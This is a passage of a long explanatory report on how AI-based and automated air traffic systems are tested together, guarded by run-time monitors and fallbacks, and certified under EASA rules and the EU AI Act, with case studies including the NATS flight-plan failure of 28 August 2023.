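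Carvell and colleagues assessed the agents one at a time. They fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance and left out coordination with those sectors to resolve conflicts. The exam therefore does not show how Hawk and Falcon would behave side by side. In an earlier trial that Karp and Iannotta reported in Aerospace America, an agent controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the sector above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising" but gave no figures. Keane and colleagues list trials with several agents in several sectors among the project's aims.

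Bluebird's technology has reached practical use sooner in recruitment, where NATS used a platform derived from it to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025 (NATS, 2026).

### Injecting faults into coordination

Bluebird's exam left coordination fixed, but a thorough joint test would deliberately damage it. Mutation testing offers a way to measure whether such a test is any good. Engineers make many copies of a program, put one small fault into each, and count how many of these mutants the tests expose:

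mutation score = mutants exposed ÷ (all mutants − mutants that behave like the original)

If the tests expose 171 of 200 mutants and 10 of the others behave exactly like the original, those 10 are excluded and the score is 171 out of 190, or 90%. In TCAS II, for example, a mutant could lack the rule that makes one unit reverse when both aircraft choose the same direction at the same moment. Every test with a single equipped aircraft would pass, and so would most tests with two. A test suite that misses this mutant would probably miss a real programming error in the same place.

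When products come from several companies, testers can inject faults into the messages between them. This also works for trained models, which have no individual line of code to alter. Testers can drop a message, delay it, send it twice, reverse its direction, or keep repeating an old one. Delays deserve particular attention because a loop that settles with data one minute old may oscillate with data ten minutes old. Testers should also combine faults, since a backup may cope with a lost message but not with a lost message and a slow pilot.

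In *A Mutation Analysis-Based Approach for Testing Coordination Mechanisms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Boukelloul, Dehimi and colleagues (2025) switched off a simulated en-route controller. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, to find flight paths for 20 aircraft with as many conflicts as possible. Finally, they switched the controller back on and counted the conflicts it resolved. They called this mutation testing, but they put no faults in the controller. Each "mutant" marked a point on a route where a conflict could occur.

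The researchers' headline result, 417 of 428 conflicts resolved (97.43%), comes from a single test case. The controller was one hand-written program that changed only altitudes, so no separately built systems interacted. The listed settings give horizontal separation distances of 500 and 1,000 nautical miles, whereas en-route control typically uses five. If the program used those values, most of its conflicts would not count as conflicts in practice. On the researchers' own scale, the controller failed all six of the hardest cases because some conflicts remained after ten rounds of adjustment.

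Their search for difficult traffic is still a useful idea. In the hardest case, the number of resolved conflicts fell from 418 after the first round to 410 after the second, and was still only 417 after the tenth. Changing some altitudes apparently created new conflicts, much like the domino effect. But the study gives no reliable estimate of how well en-route coordination withstands faults.

### From the laboratory to live traffic

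Testers can run systems together in a laboratory, run them in shadow mode alongside live operations, or let them influence a limited amount of real traffic. In shadow mode, a system receives live data and logs its outputs, but nobody acts on them.

| Setting | Real data and delays | Reactions of other systems | Rare situations on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory simulation | Only as far as testers model them | Yes, if their makers supply working copies | Yes |
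| Silent running | Yes | No | No |
| Limited live trial | Yes | Yes, for systems active in the trial | No |

Bluebird planned a silent trial for 2026. According to Karp and Iannotta, live flight data would flow one way out of the control centre at Swanwick, and the agent would instruct virtual aircraft in the twin. The researchers would compare its performance with the duty controllers' performance. This would add late messages, missing data and real demand to the test. But once the agent gives an aircraft a different instruction from the controller's, the virtual aircraft leaves the path of the real one. The controllers continue to react to the real aircraft, so the traffic in the twin increasingly differs from the traffic they are handling. The comparison is therefore meaningful over the next few minutes, but over an afternoon the test becomes mostly a simulation.

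Silent running can still reveal some interactions if several companies compare their logs. In the two-sector example, the flow tool and the airline's tool would each have recorded a recommendation to move eight flights south at the same time, and an engineer looking at both logs would have spotted the double correction. The logs would not show the oscillation that followed, because no flights moved and neither tool had a new overload to correct. To find it, the engineer would have to feed both recommendations into a simulator and let the tools respond.

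A live trial includes those responses. *Operation Blue Skies*, which will use AI to reduce contrails (the ice clouds behind aircraft, some of which warm the climate), is a British example. The University of Cambridge's *Operation Blue Skies takes off* (2026) describes two winter trials planned over the eastern half of the North Atlantic. AI models will identify where small altitude changes would help most. Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI) says the changes will go through normal air traffic control channels on about 20 to 40 test days each winter. Controllers can therefore refuse a change that would cause a conflict.

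Such a trial could show whether several flights end up competing for the same contrail-free altitude, and how much work that creates for controllers. Over 80 test days, an interaction that arises on one day in ten would almost certainly appear. One that arises on one day in 100 would have a 55% chance of appearing, and the trial would have to run for 300 days to raise that chance to 95%. The results would apply mainly to oceanic traffic in winter, with the tools in use at the time.

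Because trials are far too short to measure accident rates, testers can count more frequent warning signs, such as losses of separation, repeated route changes or TCAS instructions. At the European rate of one TCAS instruction per 7,259 flight hours, a million hours would contain about 138, enough to detect a rise of a third but not one of 10%. The relation between these events and accidents may also change with the software. A new tool could halve the number of TCAS instructions by solving the easy conflicts early, while the remaining instructions came from conflicts that two systems had already made worse.

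## Monitors, fallback and the controller's part

Tests and trials will always miss some failures, so designers also add protection that works while a system is in use. In run-time assurance, a complex system makes the decisions, a simpler monitor checks them, and a trusted fallback takes over if something goes wrong. This lets operators use software that nobody can fully verify. But engineers developed the method mainly to protect one aircraft or machine at a time, and in shared airspace the monitors and fallbacks also react to each other.

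### A monitor for one aircraft

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio to pull up. An automatic system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could not have flown the training mission, but it only had to detect an imminent crash and perform one manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the same idea works whether the pilot is a person or an AI-based system.

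Control engineers proposed this arrangement in 1998 under the name Simplex, and the standards body ASTM published a version for drones in 2017. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe how the revised standard divides the work:

1. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency before the trusted components use them.
2. The complex function, such as a trained policy, proposes an action.
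3. A safety monitor checks the proposal, the aircraft's behaviour, or both.
4. If the monitor finds a problem, a switch gives control to a recovery function, such as levelling off, holding or landing.

The fallback can be much less capable than the system it replaces, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also stresses. If a delivery drone's policy misbehaves, the fallback only needs to land the drone safely, without delivering the package. But according to Nagarajan and colleagues, the designer needs both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can handle it for every condition in which the complex function may operate. If either is missing for some condition, the designer has to add it or exclude that condition.

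The monitor's task is also easier than the AI's. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that predicting whether an aircraft will be safe for the next few seconds is much simpler than navigating it to its destination. Hobbs and colleagues note that a manufacturer can update the AI without repeating the proof, because the proof covers only the monitor and the fallback.

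That last advantage is smaller in shared airspace. If an update makes the monitor trip ten times as often, the proof for that aircraft still holds, but nearby aircraft have to deal with ten times as many sudden fallback manoeuvres.

The evidence from real flights is good but narrow. The F-16 system entered service in 2014. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests in which on-board monitors checked for hazards such as loss of control and nearby structures, then commanded manoeuvres to avoid them. Some designs adjust the AI's command only as much as safety requires, instead of replacing it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes such a filter, based on barrier functions, on an F-16 test jet. But unlike the ground and buildings, other aircraft may move when an aircraft turns to avoid them.

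### How early a monitor has to act

A monitor has to act before separation is lost, and acting just before may be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. At slightly more than 30 metres they still obey the rule, but if they are closing too fast to turn away, they will break it. The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback could still prevent a violation if it took over now.

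Suppose two aircraft are a distance d apart and closing at speed v, and the required separation is D. If neither changes course, they lose separation after (d − D) ÷ v. Detection, switching and the manoeuvre all have to finish before then:

t(detect) + t(switch) + t(manoeuvre) < (d − D) ÷ v

For example, two airliners fly head-on at the same altitude, each at 480 knots, so they close at 16 nautical miles a minute. The monitor takes 10 seconds to confirm the problem. Switching to the fallback, sending a new instruction and waiting for the pilot to respond takes 25 seconds, and climbing 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute takes another 40 seconds. In those 75 seconds the aircraft close by 20 nautical miles. If the required separation is 5 nautical miles, the monitor has to first detect the problem while they are more than 25 nautical miles apart. If a controller first spends 45 seconds studying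 the situation, that distance rises to 37 nautical miles.

At that range, the AI may have been about to solve the conflict with a small turn a minute later. A monitor that intervenes early therefore interrupts the AI many times when nothing is wrong. According to *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023), existing designs are often overly cautious and can still, in principle, let safety violations through. In tests with simulated aircraft, the paper's method guaranteed safety while leaving the experimental controller in charge more of the time.

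A monitor can compare the situation with a safe region that engineers calculated in advance, or it can simulate the fallback manoeuvre during the flight. Hobbs and colleagues find that simulation works better in complicated or changing surroundings, but its forecasts are less reliable for longer manoeuvres. In traffic, the simulation also has to include the other aircraft. If both airliners in the example have the same monitor and the same fallback, both start to climb. After 40 seconds each has gained 1,000 feet as planned, but they are still at the same altitude. Fallbacks meant to keep aircraft separated would therefore need some equivalent of TCAS II's coordination messages.

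### The safety filter in European research

A European research call, CORDIS's *ATM application-oriented research for Artificial Intelligence (AI) for aviation*, includes a related idea called a safety filter. The filter would use rules based on expert knowledge to classify a model's predictions as valid or invalid "without human intervention". For example, it might reject a predicted climb too steep for the aircraft type, or a forecast of 400 flights an hour in a sector that has never had more than 45.

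A filter that rejects absurd outputs takes few resources to run, but it would miss a forecast of 38 flights when 46 will arrive, because 38 is a plausible number. The model's own estimate of its uncertainty could serve as an extra check, but *GURU* (2026) notes that these estimates become less reliable when the data differ from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most.

A filter that checks only one tool also cannot detect a harmful combination of proposals. In the two-sector example, separate filters would have approved both tools' proposals because each was harmless alone. To catch the double correction, a filter would need both proposals before either took effect, so the companies would have to send them to a common point.

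### When switching makes things worse

A monitor can cause a new problem if it keeps switching between the AI and the fallback, which engineers call chattering. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched designs, which return control to the AI as soon as the situation is safe again, from latched designs, which keep the fallback in control until a specified release condition is met.

Suppose a sector can take 40 flights an hour, but after a faulty update an AI planning tool fills it with 42. The monitor switches to a cautious written rule, which plans for 36. If the monitor returns control to the tool as soon as the planned number drops below 40, the tool raises it to 42 again. Every update then reroutes six flights, although the written rule alone would have moved them only once.

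The usual remedy is hysteresis, using different thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. The monitor might trip above 40 but release only below 34. At 36, the written rule stays in charge. If demand later falls by three flights, the rule plans for 33 and the monitor releases control. The tool then plans for 39, which is within the limit. The gap between the thresholds must be at least as large as the jump the switch causes, which is six flights here.

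Switching can also disturb traffic directly, for instance when the plan is replaced while some flights are halfway through a route change. Suppose each switch doubles the deviation from the plan, and whichever system is in control, the AI or the fallback, then halves it every ten minutes. Either system would settle the traffic if left in control. But if the monitor switches every five minutes, the deviation grows by about 41% from one switch to the next, and a deviation of 10 flights reaches 40 after four switches.

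A minimum hold time prevents this. If each switch multiplies the deviation by μ and it then decays at a rate λ, the deviation shrinks from one switch to the next only if

μ·e^(−λτ) < 1, which gives τ > ln μ ÷ λ

where τ is the time between switches. In the example, τ has to be more than ten minutes. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) presents an algorithm that calculates such hold times for systems whose exact behaviour is unknown. When it cannot certify a learned controller as safe, it uses a known stabilising fallback. The mathematics covers linear systems, so applying it to air traffic would take further work.

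Hold times should normally apply only to the return from the fallback to the AI. Delaying the switch to the fallback would use up the seconds that the timing condition requires.

### When many monitors trip together

Suppose 30 delivery drones lose their data link at the same moment. Each has a sensible fallback, which is to fly back to the depot and land. The depot can take one drone every 30 seconds, so if they all arrive together with ten minutes of battery left, only 20 can land there in time. A test with one drone, or even ten, would have found no problem.

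A coordinated fallback would give the drones different landing sites, altitudes and waiting times. The operator has to assign these before take-off, because the drones may be unable to communicate when the fallback is needed. The number of emergency landing places then limits how many drones can fly at once. If several companies rely on the same car park for emergencies, they have to keep a single shared count of its spaces.

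Monitors can also trip one after another. If a drone stops suddenly, the one behind may get too close and trip its own monitor. As in the domino effect, denser traffic makes such chains much longer, so a fleet could operate for months with isolated monitor trips and then have a long chain of them on a busy day.

When several monitors on one aircraft recommend different fallbacks, the ASTM standard described by Nagarajan and colleagues requires clear priorities so that the switch receives a single choice. Nagarajan and colleagues ask researchers to study this problem in more detail. No component chooses between the fallbacks of aircraft from different companies. An earlier call published by CORDIS asked for research to better understand the complex failures that can follow when automation degrades in a system of systems.

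### Why two channels may be little better than one

A fallback is useful only if it works when the main system has failed. Suppose two channels each fail at a rate of one in 10,000 per hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. Let p be the failure rate of one channel and β the shared fraction:

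P(both fail) ≈ β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

The first term is 0.05 × 1/10,000, or five in a million. The second is about 0.9 in 100 million, which is negligible by comparison. The pair is therefore about 500 times as likely to fail as it would be if the failures were independent.

Adding a third channel would help very little if the same causes disabled it too. If failures were independent, the chance of losing all three channels would be one in a trillion, but if 5% of failures were shared, it would still be about five in a million. The shared fraction, β, would have to be 0.01% to bring the chance of a shared failure down to one in 100 million. The 5% is an assumption, and the real figure is hard to measure because engineers see so few double failures.

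### The UK failure of 28 August 2023

On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped both copies of the system that processes flight plans for NATS. The system was conventional software, not AI. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reconstructs the incident.

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and the airline had filed it correctly. EUROCONTROL's computers added waypoints, as usual, and passed the plan on. The British system then had to find the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did include DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

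The system therefore calculated that the flight would leave British airspace long before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

The two copies were in separate rooms with separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The backup was mainly meant to cover hardware and connection failures. Effectively all failures caused by errors in the software's logic would affect both copies.

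The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without this combination occurring. By the 3/n rule, that record was compatible with a failure rate as high as one in five million plans. NATS's design document required the software to handle duplicate waypoint names, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, failed to code part of the logic. Testing did not reveal the omission.

Restarting the flight-plan system did not help, because a separate message system kept the unprocessed plan at the front of its queue. Each time engineers restored the connection, the message system sent the plan again and the flight-plan system stopped again. Both systems were working as designed. NATS's engineers knew each system well but did not work out how the two were interacting. NATS contacted the supplier's engineers more than four hours after the failure began. They worked out the interaction and then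 identified the solution within about half an hour. No hold time would have broken this loop, because the plan was still in the queue.

The review panel concluded that the design should have isolated the faulty plan. NATS argued that the software could not tell whether one plan was affected or many, so stopping everything was the safest response. That is a reasonable argument for stopping the first copy, but a much weaker one for giving the backup the same plan. With hindsight, Frequentis Comsoft agreed that the design should have prevented this.

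The final fallback was for staff to type in plans by hand. This cut capacity from about 800 plans an hour to 60. Controllers' computers held data for the next four hours of flights, but those data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or altitude. NATS and EUROCONTROL therefore limited the traffic in stages:

| Time | Flights allowed per hour in UK airspace |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 |
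| 12:20 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |
| 15:24 | Restrictions begin to ease |
| 18:03 | All restrictions lifted |

The restrictions could delay only aircraft still on the ground in Europe and neighbouring regions. Aircraft already on their way, or leaving from elsewhere, kept coming. The failure affected over 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million. The fallback held up most flights but kept them safe, and the review found no reports of safety incidents as a direct result of the failure.

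A differently written backup might have processed the plan correctly. *GURU* notes that in the nuclear industry, too, the main common-cause concern is faults shared by identical copies of software, and that the established defence is to use different designs. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but cited the cost of developing and checking a second system as a reason not to do it for flight plans. Neither NATS nor its supplier knew of another air traffic provider that had a second flight-plan system of a different design.

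Using different designs reduces shared failures but doesn't eliminate them. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if failures were independent. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult.

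### Interference with satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is another shared cause that has nothing to do with AI. Aircraft use the signals to find their position, which they then broadcast to others. Jamming drowns out the signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. In spring 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month after interference forced two of its aircraft to turn back. Approaches to the airport relied on GPS at the time, so the pilots had no suitable alternative.

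If jamming removes the position signal over a city, every run-time monitor that depends on it may trip at once, as with the 30 drones returning to their depot. Spoofing may trip none of them, because a monitor that uses the same false position as the AI-based system will allow manoeuvres that are safe only where the aircraft appears to be.

To detect spoofing, a monitor needs a second source of position that does not rely on satellites, such as ground radar. TCAS II has some protection because it measures distance without satellites. Small drones flying low between buildings have fewer alternatives because radar often cannot detect them there, although cameras or signals from phone masts might help.

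### Shared models, suppliers and training data

AI adds ways for systems to fail together, and a buyer may not know about them. For example, two companies could sell tools with different names and displays built on the same model. The examples in the next table are hypothetical.

| What two systems share | How they could fail together | A more independent choice |
|---|---|---|
| An underlying model | Both misjudge the same unusual traffic | A fallback based on written rules |
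| Training data | Both underestimate a type of storm that is rare in the recordings | Data from another region, or a physical model |
| A simulator | Both learn to exploit the same error in it | Testing in a different simulator |
| A supplier | One faulty update reaches both overnight | Updating one and waiting before updating the other |
| A weather forecast | Both send flights through a gap that closes | A second forecast, or wider margins |

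If developers train an AI-based system and its monitor on the same recordings, the monitor may be least reliable in the situations where the system is most likely to make a mistake. In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues recommend that a backup for conflict detection use a different algorithm or data source.

Using different designs seems to conflict with the need for common conventions. The conflict is smaller if companies agree only on a common rule and each write their own software to follow it, as TCAS II manufacturers do with a common standard. A mistake in the rule would still affect every system that follows it.

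### How long an overload lasts

When automated fallbacks are not enough, the controller usually has to take over. Suppose, for illustration, that a sector handles 24 aircraft with an AI-based tool, that the controller can safely handle 16 without it, and that the tool fails when the sector is full. If no more aircraft enter and one leaves every minute, the sector has too many aircraft for eight minutes. A tool that increases capacity can therefore leave the controller with more aircraft than they can safely handle when it fails.

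Eight minutes is also optimistic. Five aircraft may already be too close to the boundary to turn back. If they enter at one a minute, the number in the sector stays at 24 for the first five minutes, and the overload lasts 13 minutes instead of eight. If the failure also disables another tool that the controller relies on, the manual limit might be 10 instead of 16, and the overload would last 14 minutes even if entries stopped at once.

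A common-cause failure could be much worse. If neighbouring sectors use the same tool and all stop accepting traffic together, aircraft already in them can leave only by landing or by flying into airspace that still works normally. The calculation for one sector assumes that its neighbours can take its traffic, which may not hold in such a failure.

### What controllers do when automation fails

Measurements of how quickly controllers can take over a full sector from an AI-based tool seem to be scarce, partly because so few such tools are in use. Simulations published in 2005 by Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman give some idea of the difficulty. Experienced controllers used an automated aid for detecting conflicts, which improved their performance and reduced their mental workload when it was reliable. But when the aid was imperfect, controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict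 without it. The aid was not a modern AI-based system, and the experiments tested whether controllers noticed a failure, not how long they needed to regain control of a sector.

The Civil Aviation Authority's review of the UK failure, which involved another kind of automation, reports NATS's estimate that matching 80% of the system's capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year. NATS also expected more typing errors, and the panel accepted that expanding manual work this far was not justified. So once automation does much more than people can, keeping enough people to replace it may be neither affordable nor safe.

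There are still good reasons to keep people in charge. They can handle situations that no designer included in the operating conditions. During the UK failure, NATS staff identified individual flights that could safely depart without one of the scarce slots, and engineers eventually found a fault that the software could not resolve. Pham and colleagues also argue that controllers understand context better than current AI and should be able to accept, change or reject its suggestions.

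Supervising an AI is a poor way for controllers to stay ready to take over. Pham and colleagues warn that controllers who rely too heavily on AI may turn their attention elsewhere, and then need time to regain an accurate picture of the traffic. They suggest giving controllers meaningful tasks throughout and designing the transfer of control to allow for that delay. They also want the division of work between controller and AI to shift with the situation. This could keep controllers involved, but every shift is another handover, and frequent handovers have some of the same drawbacks as a chattering monitor. Their paper is conceptual, and they do not test which effect would be larger.

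SESAR warned in its 2020 research agenda that intermediate levels of automation may not be the safest. At low levels, controllers do most of the work and so know what is happening. At very high levels, the system has to manage its own failures. In between, controllers may do too little to keep close track of the traffic but still be responsible for taking over when it is hardest to handle.

### Starting where traffic is light

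The agenda suggested introducing high levels of automation first at night, or in oceanic or low-density airspace. If the sector in the earlier example never has more than 14 aircraft at night, the controller can take over all of them without exceeding the manual limit of 16. Over the ocean, aircraft usually fly much further apart, which leaves more time to detect a fault and switch to the fallback, though communication can be slower.

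Light traffic alone does not make the fallback safe. The Überlingen collision happened on a quiet night, with only one controller at work. If an operator uses automation to justify cutting night staff, it could remove the margin that made night a good time to introduce the automation. Operating in quiet airspace also provides little evidence about how the system would perform in dense traffic.

An operator could then raise the limit gradually, based on measured takeovers. Let M be the number of aircraft a controller can handle unaided, r the number that leave each minute, T the longest overload that controllers have managed safely in tests, and s the time needed to stop new entries. If aircraft enter as fast as they leave until then, the number in the sector should not exceed

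N = M + r·(T − s)

With a manual limit (M) of 16 aircraft, one departure a minute, a safe overload of three minutes and one minute to stop entries, the traffic limit would be 18 aircraft, well below the 24 the tool could handle. M may also fall over time if controllers seldom work without the tool. To maintain it, they would need regular practice, either in a simulator or by switching the tool off when traffic is light enough.

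## Certification rules and responsibility for the combined system

A limit on how many aircraft a controller may handle with an AI tool works only if somebody can set and enforce it. In Europe, EASA and the national aviation authorities have that power. They approve products and oversee organisations one at a time, and EASA is now adding rules for AI to this structure. Very little in those rules covers how several approved systems behave together.

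### One tool on its way to approval

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 contains worked examples, including a model that predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend. Suppose a supplier wants to sell such a model to an air traffic provider, whose controllers would use its forecasts to find conflicts. (The figures below are illustrative.)

The supplier first describes the tool's purpose, the conditions in which it should work and the person's role. This description determines the tool's level. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) explains that Level 1 systems support a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may run with little or no human intervention in real time. A tool that only displays a forecast is Level 1, while one that issues altitude instructions under a controller's supervision is Level 2.

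The safety assessment covers what happens if the forecast is wrong. A controller who trusted a wrong forecast could miss a conflict. The amount of evidence EASA expects depends on how severe the consequences are and how heavily people rely on the output.

Most of that evidence comes from learning assurance. The supplier has to show that its data cover the stated conditions. Two million recorded climbs sound like plenty, but they may include only 300 by one aircraft type in winter. The supplier also keeps some flights out of training and tests the finished model on them. If a share p̂ of n independent test forecasts falls outside the tolerance, then with 95% confidence the true share p is at most

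p ≤ p̂ + √(ln 20 ÷ 2n)

If 1% of 10,000 test climbs fall outside the tolerance, the upper limit is about 2.2%. The supplier then checks that the model responds smoothly to small changes in its inputs and repeats the main tests after moving the model to the operational computer, where rounding may change the results.

This calculation assumes that future flights resemble the test flights. If another company's planning tool starts holding aircraft level for longer before they climb, the 2.2% figure no longer applies, even though the model and its test results have not changed.

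Human factors come next. Controllers need to know when to distrust the forecast, how to override it and what to do without it. EASA stresses that putting a person in the loop is not enough, and asks whether that person could realistically do what is expected in abnormal conditions. If the remaining risk is too high, the supplier can add a monitor or a fallback, such as a conventional model of aircraft performance.

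Once the tool is in service, its users record its errors and compare them with thresholds agreed beforehand. Rising errors would show that something had changed, but might not show what. The supplier would probably retrain the model on recent traffic. If a competitor's tool had caused the change, retraining would adapt one product to the other, even though nobody had decided that the two should work together.

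A separate EU scheme, introduced in 2023, covers ground equipment. EASA certifies equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft or talk to pilots. Flow-management equipment generally needs only a statement of compliance from the provider or an approved manufacturer. The same climb model could therefore need an EASA certificate in a controller's conflict display but only a statement in a planning tool. EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) proposed updates to the scheme's guidance after the agency had issued its first approvals to designers and manufacturers.

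### The missing second proposal

The concept paper is non-binding guidance. EASA began turning it into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA's web page for the notice describes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, meant to maintain the current level of safety. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them.

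These specifications are general, and a second proposal is supposed to connect them to the separate rulebooks for each branch of aviation. Unmanned Airspace (2025) reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. It had not appeared by 10 September, when Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described it as a future step. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* lists only the first AI proposal.

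The delay matters for interacting systems because the second proposal will affect nearly everyone involved. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists the rules the agency intends to amend, including those for air traffic providers, ground equipment, airline operations, controller licensing and drone traffic services. The proposal could amend all of these rules at once to require that systems be tested together.

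The guidance has moved ahead of the rules. The 2024 version covers only machine learning, so it would not fully address an optimisation program like Project Bluebird's Falcon. According to EASA (2026), the proposed third version, published in June, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which includes written rules) and Level 3 systems. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August. The learned separation policies for delivery drones would fall under these additions, which are the newest and least settled part of the guidance.

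### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Most of the Act does not apply directly to civil aviation. Instead, Article 108 amends aviation's own Basic Regulation so that the European Commission must take Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. That section covers risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

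An air traffic provider therefore has to wait for EASA and the Commission to write its duties into aviation law, and can't determine them from the AI Act alone. The phrase "take into account" leaves EASA and the Commission some freedom in writing those duties.

Article 108 originally covered airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a law meant to simplify it. The Omnibus was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The text that negotiators agreed in May (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) adds the same link to the articles on aircrew, airline operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers.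 Software that an airline uses to plan routes could now be covered.

But the same text narrows the meaning of "safety component". A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. Systems that only optimise performance or make a service more efficient do not count. An airline planning tool sold to save fuel would probably fall outside the definition, even if its reroutes helped overload a sector. EASA could still regulate the tool under its ordinary aviation powers, but the AI Act would not give it a reason to.

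Three passages in the Act come close to addressing several AI systems acting together:

- Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems.
- The technical documentation must describe, where applicable, how a system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems.
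- Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its system after sale and, where relevant, to analyse its interaction with other AI systems.

Article 72 is the most useful of these for air traffic, but it lies outside Chapter III, Section 2, so Article 108 does not extend it to aviation. By contrast, the Council of the European Union's text of the 2026 amendment requires future machinery rules to reflect Article 72 as well as Section 2. The duty to analyse interactions may therefore end up clearer for a factory robot than for an air traffic planning tool. EASA does expect monitoring in service and is free to add such an analysis. But the questions that its September paper lists for regulators to ask applicants do not include which other AI-based systems will act on the same traffic. "Operational context" could cover this if the regulator thinks to ask about it.

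Article 15 also deals with feedback loops, but only in systems that continue to learn in use. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The requirement would cover a forecasting model that keeps learning from traffic it has altered. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a frozen model that developers retrain once a year. It does not apply to two planning tools that move the same flights back and forth, because they don't learn.

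| Text | Latest status | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's general AI specifications (NPA 2025-07) | Comments closed in March 2026; responses pending in September | None announced |
| EASA's rules for each branch of aviation | Not yet proposed | Planned for 2026 |
| AI Act's link to aviation law | Extended in July 2026 | Depends on the aviation rules |
| AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products | Postponed | 2 August 2028 |

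European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but the deadlines for air traffic providers will come from the aviation rules.

### What a provider must assess when it changes something

An older law, Regulation (EU) 2017/373, comes much closer to requiring tests of combined systems. It governs Europe's providers of air traffic services and applies whether or not a change involves AI. It calls the people, procedures and equipment that together perform a function a "functional system". A provider that plans to change its functional system must notify its authority, which decides whether to review the change.

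An air traffic service provider's assessment must cover the parts that change and how they interact with the rest of the functional system and with their operating context. It must also cover the transition into service and planned degraded modes. The provider must then argue, with evidence, that the service will meet its safety criteria and continue to do so, and must specify what it will monitor to confirm this.

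This is a demanding rule, and "context" is broad enough to include a neighbouring provider's AI tool. If a change affects other providers, the providers involved must work out together how they depend on one another and which assumptions they share. Each may use only the agreed assumptions in its own safety case. These assumptions resemble the assume-guarantee contracts described earlier, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to prove that they are compatible over time.

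This duty is limited in three ways. First, airlines and other aviation businesses take part only "where feasible". Second, a provider of another service, such as flow management, has to show that its service behaves as specified in a specified context, but the air traffic service provider is the one that judges safety in the air. Third, the duty applies only when a provider plans a change to its own functional system. An airline's new planning software would not trigger it, even though the software may change how traffic behaves.

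An airline must use its management system to identify hazards that its activities create. But it usually knows little about the tools that forecast sector loads, so it may have no reason to think of its route planner as a hazard to a sector.

### Failures that a fault tree leaves out

Even a provider that wants to assess interactions may choose a method that can't find them. HUCAN, a European research project on certifying highly automated air traffic systems, criticises fault-tree methods centred on component failure for missing feedback and dynamic interaction.

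A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. Suppose any of three planning tools can overload a sector with a bad recommendation, each makes one in 10,000 updates, and a supervisor misses one bad recommendation in 100. Assuming independence, the chance of an overload at any update is

3 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 3 in a million

The sector can also become overloaded if all three tools correctly detect the same imbalance and each corrects it. The total does not include this event, because no tool has failed and the supervisor has seen three sensible recommendations.

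An analyst could add a box labelled "tools correct too much together" to the tree, but would then have to give it a probability. In a loop, that probability can jump from almost zero to almost one when someone installs another tool. The analyst would need to study the loop first to estimate it, and the tree would then add little.

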